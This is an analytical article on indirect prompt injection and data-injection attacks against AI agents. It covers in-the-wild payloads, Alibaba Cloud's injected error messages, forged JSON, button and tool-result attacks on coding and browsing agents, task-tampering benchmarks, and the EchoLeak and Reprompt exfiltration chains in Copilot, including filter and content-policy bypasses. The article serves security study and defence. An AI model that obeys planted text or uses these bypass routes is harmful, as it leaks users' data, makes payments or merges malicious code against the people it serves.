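The researchers first searched for phrases common in known injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. This produced far too many results, most of them from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. They then used Gemini to judge what each suspicious passage was for and whether it belonged to the page around it. Finally, people checked the results.

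Most of the surviving instructions fell into a few types. Many were pranks, such as invisible text meant to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners asked for particular context to be included in any summary of their page, a request Google considers benign. Others wanted assistants to promote their business over competitors, and one elaborate example seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Some instructions were meant to keep AI systems away, including one that sent them to a page that never stopped loading, presumably to waste their resources.

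A small number of the injections aimed to steal data, and the example Google shows was a website author's experiment. Several sites contained instructions to delete every file on the user's machine, which the researchers thought unlikely to succeed. They saw little use of the more advanced data-stealing techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google gave no count or percentage for any of these types. It reported that malicious detections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a starting number, this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login or refuses automated collection.

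Google's search relied on familiar phrases, which may matter more than the sites it missed. The wording that worked best for Ye and colleagues resembled a user's message and needs no stock phrase about ignoring instructions. The search could therefore have found the pranksters but missed the most capable attackers, a limitation Google partly acknowledges.

Forcepoint, a company that sells security software, published a smaller collection the same month. In Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, the company's researcher Mayur Sewani describes ten live pages that its monitoring had flagged for similar phrases. Grouped by main aim, they look like this:

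| What the text asked an AI system to do | Pages | Where the text was |
|---|---|---|
| Send money, as a $5,000 PayPal payment or a donation | 2 | A comment in the page's source; the page's metadata |
| Promote the site or its author | 2 | Nearly transparent type one pixel high; a hidden paragraph in the footer |
| Refuse to answer | 2 | A hidden block; a comment in the source |
| Hand over a secret API key, a password that programs use | 1 | A comment in the source |
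| Open the site's administration page | 1 | A comment in the source |
| Delete files, apparently backups | 1 | Visible text |
| Alter its output, possibly as a test | 1 | Text marked as hidden from view |

Two of the ten injections were promotional and one aimed to steal a secret, but these proportions cannot be generalized to the web as a whole. Sewani chose the ten as examples and does not report how many pages Forcepoint searched or how many injections it found in total.

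Some of the ten look less sinister than Sewani's labels suggest. One of the two requests for a refusal also proposed a poem about corn. The promotional paragraph in the footer included an instruction to repeat the word "cows" throughout the summary. Sewani calls the other request for a refusal the most technically sophisticated of the ten and thinks its own label, "AI funnies", was meant to mislead anyone who inspected the page, though the simpler explanation is that it was a joke. The page with the request for an API key also had an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in security-training puzzles, so it may have been such a puzzle.

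The payment requests are harder to excuse. One included an exact sum, a payment link and the steps for completing the transfer, and Sewani infers that its author meant it for immediate use. That may be right, but it does not show that an agent with access to a PayPal account ever opened the page, or that one would have paid.

He concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection across the open web, and says every case ended in a real-world action. The post documents ten instructions but no agent that followed one. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* called several of the examples "fairly innocuous".

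### A scam advert and a lure for stray agents

In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page with a much clearer criminal purpose. It advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text was aimed at the AI systems that check advertisements before publication, and claimed that a compliance team had already approved the ad.

The page contained 24 separate injection attempts. Its makers set some text at zero size, placed some far off the screen and put some inside an image file. They encoded other text so that a script would assemble it only after the page had loaded, when a quick security scan might already have finished. Repeating the message in many forms helps an attacker who doesn't know which checks the target uses, because only one copy has to get through. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker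 in actual use.

Unit 42 bases the severity ratings in the same article on what attackers wanted, because defenders can seldom see which attacks succeed. An instruction for an AI system to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no system with a database to delete has ever read it.

Unit 42 also put a visible directive at the top of its own article, asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. A scanner that looked only for text addressed to AI systems would have flagged the directive along with the attacks.

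In October 2026, investigators saw AI agents respond to hidden text that the investigators had planted themselves. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the investigators were tracking a group of agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. After publishing a first account on 4 October, the investigators noticed that some of the agents seemed to have found it. The investigators then added invisible text to their website describing a messaging service where agents could ask for help. Parts of the description were false, including a claim that the service had already helped other agents.

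Messages began to arrive on 7 October. One agent wrote that it was checking map information but would not describe its system, citing security. It also thanked the investigators after confirming that six place labels matched its own results. The investigators had traced the activity to Tencent Cloud servers, and Tencent attributed it to external model testing.

This is direct evidence that hidden text can change what agents do outside a laboratory and get them to reveal information about their work. But the text offered help to agents that were already looking for help. An agent that accepts such an offer might still refuse an order to hand over a password, and this agent did refuse some of the investigators' requests.

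### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud admitted to sending instructions to its customers' AI agents. The company rents out computing power and storage, and its command-line tool lets developers, or agents working for them, manage what they rent by typing commands. On 1 December a developer posting as ZengLeiPro reported on the Chinese forum V2EX that many of his queries had begun to fail after about an hour of normal use. Some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text written for the agent that had sent the query.

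According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text presented itself as coming from an "analysis proxy" that needed proof of who was calling. It asked the agent for:

- the computer's login name and public internet address
- the email address the developer used to sign his code
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's name and model
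- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and tools

The text also specified where to send all this. None of it had any bearing on a query about servers or bills.

The method suits the way agents work because an agent reads an error message to correct the problem and try again, so a demand for a few more details looks like the next step in the job. A developer who doesn't read the raw output of each call may see only that the agent dealt with an error.

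ZengLeiPro tested whether someone had tampered with his computer or his connection. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's digital certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud. His Mac held no extra certificate that would have let an intruder alter the traffic. He also tried curl, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, curl received the same text when it sent the official tool's complete identifying string. When he changed the version number or machine type in that string, the text no longer appeared.

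These tests pointed to Alibaba Cloud's own service, but they came from one person's machine and another forum user could not reproduce the result. The company's reply on 2 December removed most of the doubt. It said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a security policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment they came from. The company said it was trying to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use and would use the information only for security. It also said that in future it would take such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer send them as prompts.

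The company has said who sent the text and why, but its admission does not show that any data left a customer's computer. ZengLeiPro supplied nothing and never contacted the address in the text. The Hacker News found no sign that another agent had complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

The company's explanation also doesn't fully fit the tests. It blamed a high rate of requests, but the text appeared in reply to a single request that carried the tool's identifying string. The earlier hour of heavy use might have left the developer's account or connection marked as suspicious, but nobody outside the company has shown this.

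Alibaba Cloud's services have another way to tell agents from people. Its documentation page *AI Mode* describes a setting that labels each request as coming from an AI agent. The stated uses are troubleshooting and call statistics, and no evidence connects the setting to the December responses. But any service that can recognise an agent can give it a different answer from the one a person would get, and the agent's user may never see the difference.

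A list of trusted websites would not have stopped these instructions, because they came from the genuine service over a secure connection. This case supports treating tool results as untrusted, as Wang and colleagues do, even when they come from a reputable supplier.

### First in the ranking, rare in the records

In August, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published a new list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, but Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not make the list if recorded incidents alone decided the order. A shortage of records is unlikely to explain this, since OWASP says its research drew on thousands of real-world incidents.

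OWASP explains the low incident count by saying that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean examples reach a public database. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool, makes a similar case in an article by the security company ReversingLabs. He says the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data measures what has already caused harm. He reads the low count as a sign that defences are working.

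They may be, but the count would also be low if few capable attackers were trying, which is roughly what Google found on the public web, or if attacks succeeded and nobody noticed, as can happen with a silent leak. Even when a company discovers a theft, whoever records it may classify it by the data taken rather than by the injected text that caused the loss. OWASP's list has a separate entry for the disclosure of sensitive information, ranked second, and on that risk practitioners' views and the incident records largely agree.

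Conversely, practitioners ranked misinformation seventh, although it is among the most common risks in the incident data. The gap probably exists partly because a false answer appears on the screen, where somebody can check and report it.

The ranking and the incident records can both be right. The records count known harm from deployed systems, but a risk ranking must also reflect how much damage an attack could do and how many systems will be exposed to it. The potential damage and the exposure are both growing as companies give agents access to mail, money and code. An injection that could only spoil a summary in 2023 can now start a payment if the agent has permission to make one. OWASP's practitioners moved "excessive agency", meaning models with more tools, permissions or independence than they need, from sixth place to third in the same list.

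None of this proves that OWASP is right to rank prompt injection first. Its explanation fits almost any number of incidents, since many would confirm the danger and few would confirm the defensive work. Companies could provide better evidence by keeping full records of what their agents read and did, and publishing how often the agents encountered planted instructions and how often they followed them. If agents with wide permissions ran for several years under that scrutiny with few successful attacks, the case for ranking prompt injection first would be much weaker.

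## Attacks that plant false facts instead of orders

The hidden text in the "military glasses" advert included a false claim that a compliance team had already approved the ad. An AI system that accepted this claim would let the advert through without disobeying anyone, since it would still be checking the ad as its operator wanted.

An agent relies on many facts it seldom checks, such as who sent an email, which number belongs to which button on a page, and which steps of a job it has already finished. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that a stranger can forge all of these. In this attack, which they call agent data injection, the agent still does what the user asked, but with data the attacker supplied.

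### Why a model misreads a quotation mark

A mail tool usually returns messages to an agent in a format such as JSON, where braces mark the start and end of each message and quotation marks enclose field names and values. These punctuation marks, called delimiters, separate the fields that the mail service fills in, such as the sender's address, from those a stranger writes, such as the message body.

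A parser, the program that normally reads such a format, follows fixed rules. If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the tool puts a backslash before it so that the parser treats it as part of the text. The parser therefore reads a fake sender address in the body as body text, however convincing it looks.

A language model has no fixed rule for deciding where one email in a tool's output ends and the next begins. It has learned from examples what usually follows a brace or a quotation mark, and text that looks like the start of a new email usually is one. The model may therefore treat such text as a new email even when a backslash before the quotation mark shows that it is still part of the first. An attacker can put a fake second email, with a colleague's name as the sender, in the body of the first and get the model to report two emails when the tool returned one.

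Choi and colleagues describe the effect with a formula. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the data that the tool vouches for, *U* the data that strangers can write, *A* the attacker's text and *M* the model. The attack succeeds when

$$M\big(I,\,(T,\;U\Vert A)\big)\;\approx\;M\big(I,\,(T\Vert A,\;U)\big)$$

The bars again join two texts. The model answers roughly as it would if the tool itself had supplied *A*. If *A* contained an order instead, it would act like text in *I*. A defence that only keeps strangers' text from acting as instructions does not prevent the attack described by the formula above.

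The researchers tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with simple questions such as who wrote the first comment in a thread. On JSON data, the models returned the attacker's value in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of attempts. The fake punctuation did not have to be correct. With GPT-5.2, a curly quotation mark or a dollar sign worked about as well as a quotation mark with a backslash, though a parser would not have accepted any of them as a delimiter. It mattered more that the planted fields formed a complete fake record. When they did not, the success rate fell to between 11.8 and 20 percent.

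On web-page data, attacks succeeded 33.3 to 100 percent of the time, partly because web agents don't escape a page's punctuation (with backslashes, for example), so the attacker could copy the real delimiters exactly. With inexact delimiters, the success rate for GPT-5.2 dropped from 100 percent to between 20 and 53.3 percent.

### A button, a maintainer and a finished check

Choi and colleagues then attacked real products. A web agent typically reads a page as a numbered list of its text and buttons. The agent's software keeps a separate table that links the numbers to the real buttons, and the model clicks by giving a number. The researchers posted a product review containing a fake list entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the page's "Buy Now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model chose "Read More" to see the rest, and the software clicked "Buy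 Now".

This worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, which all number the elements of a page in order, so an attacker can predict an element's number. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element a random identifier.

Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission before the click. The dialog showed that Claude wanted to click on the site, but not which element or why, so a user could not tell this click from a harmless one. FPT IS's company blog post *Agent Data Injection* describes a demonstration by Choi with Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than those tested in the paper. The agent recognised the trick and refused to press "OK", but the order was already complete and the agent was looking at the receipt.

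The second demonstration exploited a precaution that developers take on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Any user can suggest a fix in the site's public threads about software errors, so a careful developer tells a coding agent to apply only the fix from a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project. The attacker posted a comment that contained a fake second comment, which carried a maintainer's name and role and recommended an installation command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all attributed the command to the maintainer.

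All three ask for approval before they run a command. Claude Code's dialog showed the command with a note saying that a maintainer had suggested it. The model had written that note based on its own misreading, so the user, the only person who could have stopped the command, saw the forged claim repeated in the approval dialog.

In the third demonstration, the attacker forged the record of a code check. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, with a description written by the proposer. When a developer asks a coding agent to review a pull request and merge it if it is sound, the agent reads the description and then fetches the changed code. The attacker's description included a fake version of that second step, with a tool call and a result showing harmless code. The same three coding agents treated the step as done, approved the harmless code and moved to merge the real change.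 In the Claude Code demonstration, that change put a malicious script in a login page. Claude Code's dialog showed the pull request's number but nothing about the code.

This last forgery is the hardest to prepare, because the tags that mark an agent's tool calls are normally visible only on the vendor's servers. The researchers used jailbreaks to make the models output these tags. Choi told The Hacker News that the method worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, though the effort varied. A vendor's large and small models also tend to share a format, so an attacker can start with the small one, which is easier to jailbreak.

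The paper confirms that each attack worked on the named products but gives no success rates. In a real attack, the user must also ask for the right task and, for the coding agents under default settings, approve the result. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the method outside research.

Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied by publication. Choi later told The Hacker News that the three large companies had confirmed that the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

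### Orders and forged data against the same defences

The researchers compared forged data with planted orders using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing agents. They ran its 935 planted orders and 108 forged-data attacks of their own against an agent running on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, the orders succeeded in 0.2 percent of attempts and the forged data in 49.1 percent.

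Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that looks for planted orders, flagged 326 of the 935 orders and none of the 108 forgeries. Another defence had a second model judge whether the agent's actions still matched the user's request. It allowed 94 of the forgeries and referred 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of them. The poor result makes sense because the agent was still doing the user's task.

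The gap between 0.2 and 49.1 percent probably overstates how much better false facts work than orders. The orders came from a benchmark that had been public since 2024, while the forgeries were new, so the test also compares familiar attacks with unfamiliar ones. Orders reworded for GPT-5.2, as Ye and colleagues varied theirs, might have succeeded more often.

### Answers that seem to come from a tool

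The forged check imitated a tool's result, and separate evidence shows that models give such results extra weight. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models problems to solve, along with wrong answers. For example, the answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a calculator tool might report 137. The model can then use the reported value or work out its own.

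In the arithmetic tests, all nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when it appeared in a tool's output than in the user's message. The tool's name made little difference, but the user's wording had a larger effect. Every model gave more wrong answers when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points.

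Kawada and Kellis describe what happens with an equation. Let *v* be the suggested answer and *y* another possible answer. The model gives them probabilities *q* before it sees the suggestion and *p* afterwards:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)}=w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}+\phi(v)$$

The term *φ*(*v*) is the push that the suggestion gives to *v*, and *w* is the weight the model keeps on its earlier preference between the two answers. For a reasoner who combines evidence by the rules of probability, *w* is 1. For the nine models, *w* was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the suggestion came from the user, and between 0 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. Attributing the suggestion to a tool therefore strengthens the push towards the suggested answer and also makes the model discount what it would otherwise have answered. With the small model Gemma-4-E4B, *w* fell to 0, so the earlier preference no longer counted.

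The models responded to a claim about where the answer came from, and anyone can type "my calculator showed". Trusting an actual calculator more than a person's guess is reasonable. Kawada and Kellis argue that if a model judges origin only from text, whoever can write that text gets the extra trust. A reliable mark of origin has to be something the writer cannot produce, such as a cryptographic code that software checks outside the context window.

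Developers also cannot assume that a model will reject a false value just because it can spot the error. In one set of logic puzzles, the twelve models in the wider study adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers they had rejected in a separate test that only asked them to judge those answers.

These experiments had no attacker and used open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how often a forged tool result would fool a leading commercial agent. Models also differ in how much a source's credentials sway them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models misleading answers to multiple-choice questions, along with a stated accuracy rate for the source. When that rate rose from 20 to 90 percent, a Gemma model's deference to the wrong answer rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent, while a Qwen model's stayed between 25 and 29 percent. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026)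 found that models committed to a planted opinion far more often when the text presented it as their own earlier judgement, though the effect was much weaker in newer models. That test used moral dilemmas, but a forged record of a finished check similarly presents a planted claim as the agent's own earlier work.

### Changing the outcome of the user's task

An attacker doesn't need to forge punctuation or a tool result if the agent has to read the attacker's own statement anyway. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built a benchmark around this situation. They call the attack task tampering because it corrupts the outcome of the agent's current task without giving it a new one.

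In one case, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives a reason to refund $1,074.99. The task requires the agent to read that evidence and issue a refund, so the attack only needs to change the amount.

The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in a company's office software, an open-source project and an online marketplace. The attacker is always an ordinary participant, such as a vendor or a seller, who can write only where that role allows and does not know the user's exact request. For each case, the researchers wrote attacks that aim at the same harmful outcome by different means. There are 1,343 of these, plus one per case that combines several. The researchers tested the attacks on five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet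 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average success rates, first with no defence and then with a filter from a system called DRIFT that removes suspected injections from tool results.

| What the planted text tries to change | In the refund case | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | An order to pay the higher sum | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | A policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
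| The expected consequences | A lower refund will trigger a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system cannot process a lower sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | The recorded sum leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state of affairs | The authorised refund is the higher sum | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The first row is closest to a conventional planted order, but that order still concerns the user's own task. The benchmark therefore can't show whether tampering succeeds more often than an order to do something unrelated, such as forwarding a mailbox.

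Zhang and colleagues report that, without a defence, false rules, options and states all had higher average success than direct orders. Only the difference for false rules is clear, at 6.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 10.4). The intervals for the other two include zero.

In closer tests on GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filter completely removed 78 to 85 percent of the direct orders but only 26 to 34 percent of the false statements about a figure's meaning or the current state. When the researchers reworded the attacks to evade a different detector, direct orders remained among the easiest to catch.

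In one dispute, the buyer of a used camera wanted a refund after measuring a shooting speed of about 8 frames per second, although the listing promised 20. A planted order to deny the refund worked on none of the five models, but a planted claim that the manufacturer's service centre had tested the camera and found no fault worked on three. A longer text that combined several arguments worked on none. This is a single case, chosen as an example.

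Limits on which tools an agent may use also did little. Progent, which enforces such limits, let 15.4 percent of the attacks succeed, compared with 17.0 percent without a defence, because a dispute agent must be able to issue refunds. Deployed agents may be easier to mislead than these figures suggest, since every request in the benchmark settled the disputed decision or named the source that did. Real users often leave that out. But the researchers also made sure that the agent would come across the planted text, which a real attacker can't do.

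### Prompt injection or misinformation?

The usual definition of prompt injection requires planted instructions, so it does not cover a forged sender's name. One can reasonably call these attacks misinformation instead, because the agent decided sensibly on the evidence it had, much as a clerk might act on a letter with a forged letterhead. If every lie an agent reads counted as prompt injection, the term would cover most fraud.

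Choi and colleagues nevertheless class agent data injection as a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker has the same access as in other indirect attacks and exploits the same lack of boundaries inside the context window. Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether through an order or a claim. By this definition, an order to pay $1,074.99 and a false statement that $1,074.99 is the authorised sum are the same attack. But if the user asks only what reason the buyer gave, a false story about damage is misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

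Authority is a better criterion than grammar, but it can be hard to apply. Two reviewers checked 111 draft cases against the benchmark's conditions and agreed least often on the condition about authority (84.7 percent of the time), even though the cases were supposed to make authority explicit.

The examples differ in whether the system already held the correct answer. GitHub had a record of who wrote the comment, the web agent's table linked the number to "Buy Now", and the order record contained the refund. These attacks succeeded because the system used the model's reading in place of a fact that ordinary software could have supplied. That is a security flaw in the system, so these cases belong with prompt injection. The camera case is closer to plain lying. The platform's policy did treat a buyer's measurements as objective evidence, but the agent had no record that could disprove the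 service report, and a human adjudicator might have believed it too.

A defence that looks for orders will miss much of the harm done by false facts. Extending it to look for suspicious claims would be difficult, since a dispute consists of claims and the agent's job is to read them. Taking facts from the software that holds them would be more reliable. An approval dialog could show the button's real label and GitHub's own record of who wrote a comment, instead of the model's description. A payment program could check a refund against the order record before sending the money.

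Choi and colleagues tested remedies aimed at forged punctuation. Adding a short random code, which the attacker can't guess, to the names of genuine fields cut the success rate of forged data in AgentDojo from 49.1 to 28.7 percent, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 86.5 to 83.3 percent. The attacks that still worked typically added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank statement, and the agent counted it in the total even though it lacked the code. Stripping punctuation from strangers' text cut attack success on the JSON questions to 3 percent or less, but it also damaged links and file paths, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85 percent to 67–73 percent.

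In the strictest version of CaMeL, labels that record where each value came from stopped every forged-data attack, but the agent finished only 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks. Such a label can show that a statement came from the seller, but finding out whether the seller's camera works still takes independent evidence.

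## EchoLeak and later data leaks in Microsoft Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, reported a flaw to Microsoft that allowed a leak very similar to the invented one from Ana's mailbox. They called the flaw EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. By sending one email, an outsider could obtain private data from an employee's conversation with Copilot without the employee clicking anything.

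Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can email its staff, and Copilot searches the staff's mailboxes. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers bypassed the controls between the inbox and the outside world.

### From the inbox to the model

The email first had to enter Copilot's context window. Copilot looks for passages related to the user's question, so an email on one subject would come up only for questions on that subject. Aim Labs wrote a very long email, expecting the search system to split it into chunks and index each separately. Every chunk repeated the same instructions under a heading that presented it as a guide to a common office matter, such as staff induction or leave of absence. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success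 rate.

The researchers had considered a subtler method, which was to alter a few characters in a text. They expected that a language model would still understand the text but that the text's embedding might change a great deal. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". An attacker could use such copies to cover many possible questions, but would first have to learn which embedding model the target used, and Microsoft had not published that for Copilot.

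At this stage, an email from a stranger only had to be relevant for Copilot to place it beside internal documents. That would be safe only if retrieved text could not act as an instruction.

Microsoft used classifiers to screen text for indirect prompt injections, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). The classifiers could work only if planted instructions looked different from ordinary business mail. Aim Labs addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI. Office mail is full of requests to find, check and compile things, and a request that is harmless when a person reads it can be harmful when a model carries it out. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such classifiers hard to train.

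Once in the context window, the instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there, so the attacker did not need to know what the company's secrets were. Copilot's permission system did not help because it limits the assistant to material that the employee may read. That limit protects the company as long as everything the assistant reads goes back to that employee.

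The attacker could take only what was in Copilot's context window: the conversation so far, the material Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The exposure therefore depended on what the employee asked about, and a question about a merger would have exposed more than one about the canteen menu.

### From the answer to the attacker's server

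Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attack used Copilot's answer to carry the private data out of Copilot.

As in Ana's case, the data leaked as part of a web address. An address names a server but can also contain text for it, such as search terms. The server's owner receives that text as soon as the browser requests the address, even if the server sends nothing back.

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark headings, links and images. No data leaves until the chat page converts this text into working links and pictures. A link then sends its data when the user clicks it, but a picture sends its data without a click because browsers load pictures automatically. Since the attack depends on this conversion, defenders have another place to stop the leak after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

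Microsoft used a filter to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before users could click them. The filter looked for the common form of Markdown link, which puts the address right after the visible words. Markdown has another form, which puts the address elsewhere in the text and connects it to the words with a label, as a footnote does. The filter missed this form, but the chat page still turned it into a working link. The filter also missed images written this way, and because browsers load images automatically, the attack no longer needed a click.

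The browser then blocked the image because Microsoft's content security policy did not allow the attacker's domain. Such a policy, sent with a web page, lists the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. It is a stronger kind of control than a classifier because the browser enforces it whatever the model writes.

The content security policy approved several of Microsoft's own domains, including those of Teams, its chat and meeting service. One Teams service fetched the contents of any address it received. Aim Labs had the model write an image address that pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address, with the private data inside it. The browser allowed the request to Teams, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. A content security policy can restrict the browser's own requests but not what an approved server does next, so the policy was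 safe only if no approved service forwarded the data it received.

The researchers had already found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites. It required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, while the Teams route worked without any action by the employee.

The email also asked its recipient never to mention it, citing compliance, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published information, that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. Most people would ignore this visible trace.

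### Tightening the list of approved sites

Reddy and Gujral recommend a content security policy that blocks everything by default and allows only the company's own domains, without wildcards (entries that cover every service under a domain). Banning wildcards would have helped, since Microsoft's list allowed all of Teams. Restricting the list to the company's own domains would not have been enough, because the Teams service belonged to Microsoft.

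A better test for each entry is whether the service will contact an address that a stranger supplies, because such an entry can allow connections to the whole internet. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a signed media proxy, an intermediate server that fetches a picture only if its address carries a valid signature and has not expired. A model tricked into writing a new address could not produce the signature.

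Reddy and Gujral also propose keeping mail from unknown outside senders out of answers about internal projects, which would have stopped EchoLeak at the first stage. But Copilot could then no longer combine a customer's email with an internal price list unless the user asked for it. They did not reproduce the attack or test any of these defences, and their table of which defence stops which step is theoretical.

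### The fix and the question of victims

Microsoft began working on a fix in spring 2025 and changed Copilot on its own servers in May. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, the same day as Microsoft's advisory. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said customers did not need to act.

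Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral report a weaker statement from Microsoft, that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw outside research. This is weaker because a company's records can fail to show an attack that happened. Microsoft was in the best position to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but Ravia does not say how Microsoft reached its conclusion. The severity score doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw, because it rates only what an attacker could do.

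### Is an "LLM scope violation" something new?

Aim Labs calls the central step of the attack an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). Ravia defines this as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, a message from outside the company contained instructions for the model to search the company's internal information. Ravia in effect compares the model to a confused deputy.

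He argues that a narrower term than prompt injection can lead to a more specific defence. His example is buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes more data than an area of memory can hold. Programmers gave a separate name to overflows in one area, the stack, and developed a check for them. By analogy, a defence against scope violations would check for outside text influencing the use of inside data, however innocent the text sounded.

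Willison was less impressed by EchoLeak's novelty. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a post with the same title as Ravia's report, he described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products" and as another instance of the lethal trifecta.

Ravia answers that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or let the attacker extract only very limited data. EchoLeak worked during normal use and could take anything in the context window. This difference is important for potential victims, but it comes from the retrieval method and the route through Teams. The older attacks also involved the scope violation, so Willison is right about the technique.

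The term may still be useful as a design rule, but it is hard to enforce on output that carries no record of its sources. A complete ban on combining outside requests with internal data would also stop the assistant from answering a customer's question about an order. Aim Security had a commercial reason to promote a new category, since Ravia's report advertises a product that guards against it.

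Reddy and Gujral claim more for EchoLeak than the evidence supports. They write that before EchoLeak, people largely considered such attacks theoretical and there had been no confirmed real-world breaches. EchoLeak had no confirmed victims either, and researchers had already demonstrated data theft on ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Varonis, a data-security company, published two Copilot attacks in the first half of 2026 that began when the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link. Neither needed an email in the victim's mailbox, since the attacker could send the link by any channel. The link passed as safe because it led to Microsoft's own website.

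Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. A link to Copilot can contain a prewritten request. When the victim clicked the attacker's link, Copilot processed the attacker's request in the victim's logged-in session.

The attack leaked data without putting an image in the answer. Copilot can fetch web pages, and the attacker asked it to fetch an address that contained private details. Microsoft had anticipated this, so Copilot usually would not fetch an address without a good reason and could remove sensitive data from the request. Varonis gave it a reason by presenting the task as a puzzle. The researchers then found that Copilot checked for sensitive data only in the first request, so they asked it to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft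 limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

Each reply from the attacker's server contained the next instruction. In the demonstration, the request in the link obtained the user's name, and the server then requested, in turn, the local time, the user's location, other personal information and a summary of the last conversation. A security tool could not have detected these later requests by inspecting the original link, because the server could choose them based on earlier answers. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab.

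Microsoft had patched Reprompt by 14 January 2026, when Underhill (2026) reported on it in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, does concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, specifically its Enterprise Search feature, which looks through a company's mail, meetings and files. A search link could again contain text that Microsoft intended as a search query, but Copilot also followed instructions in it.

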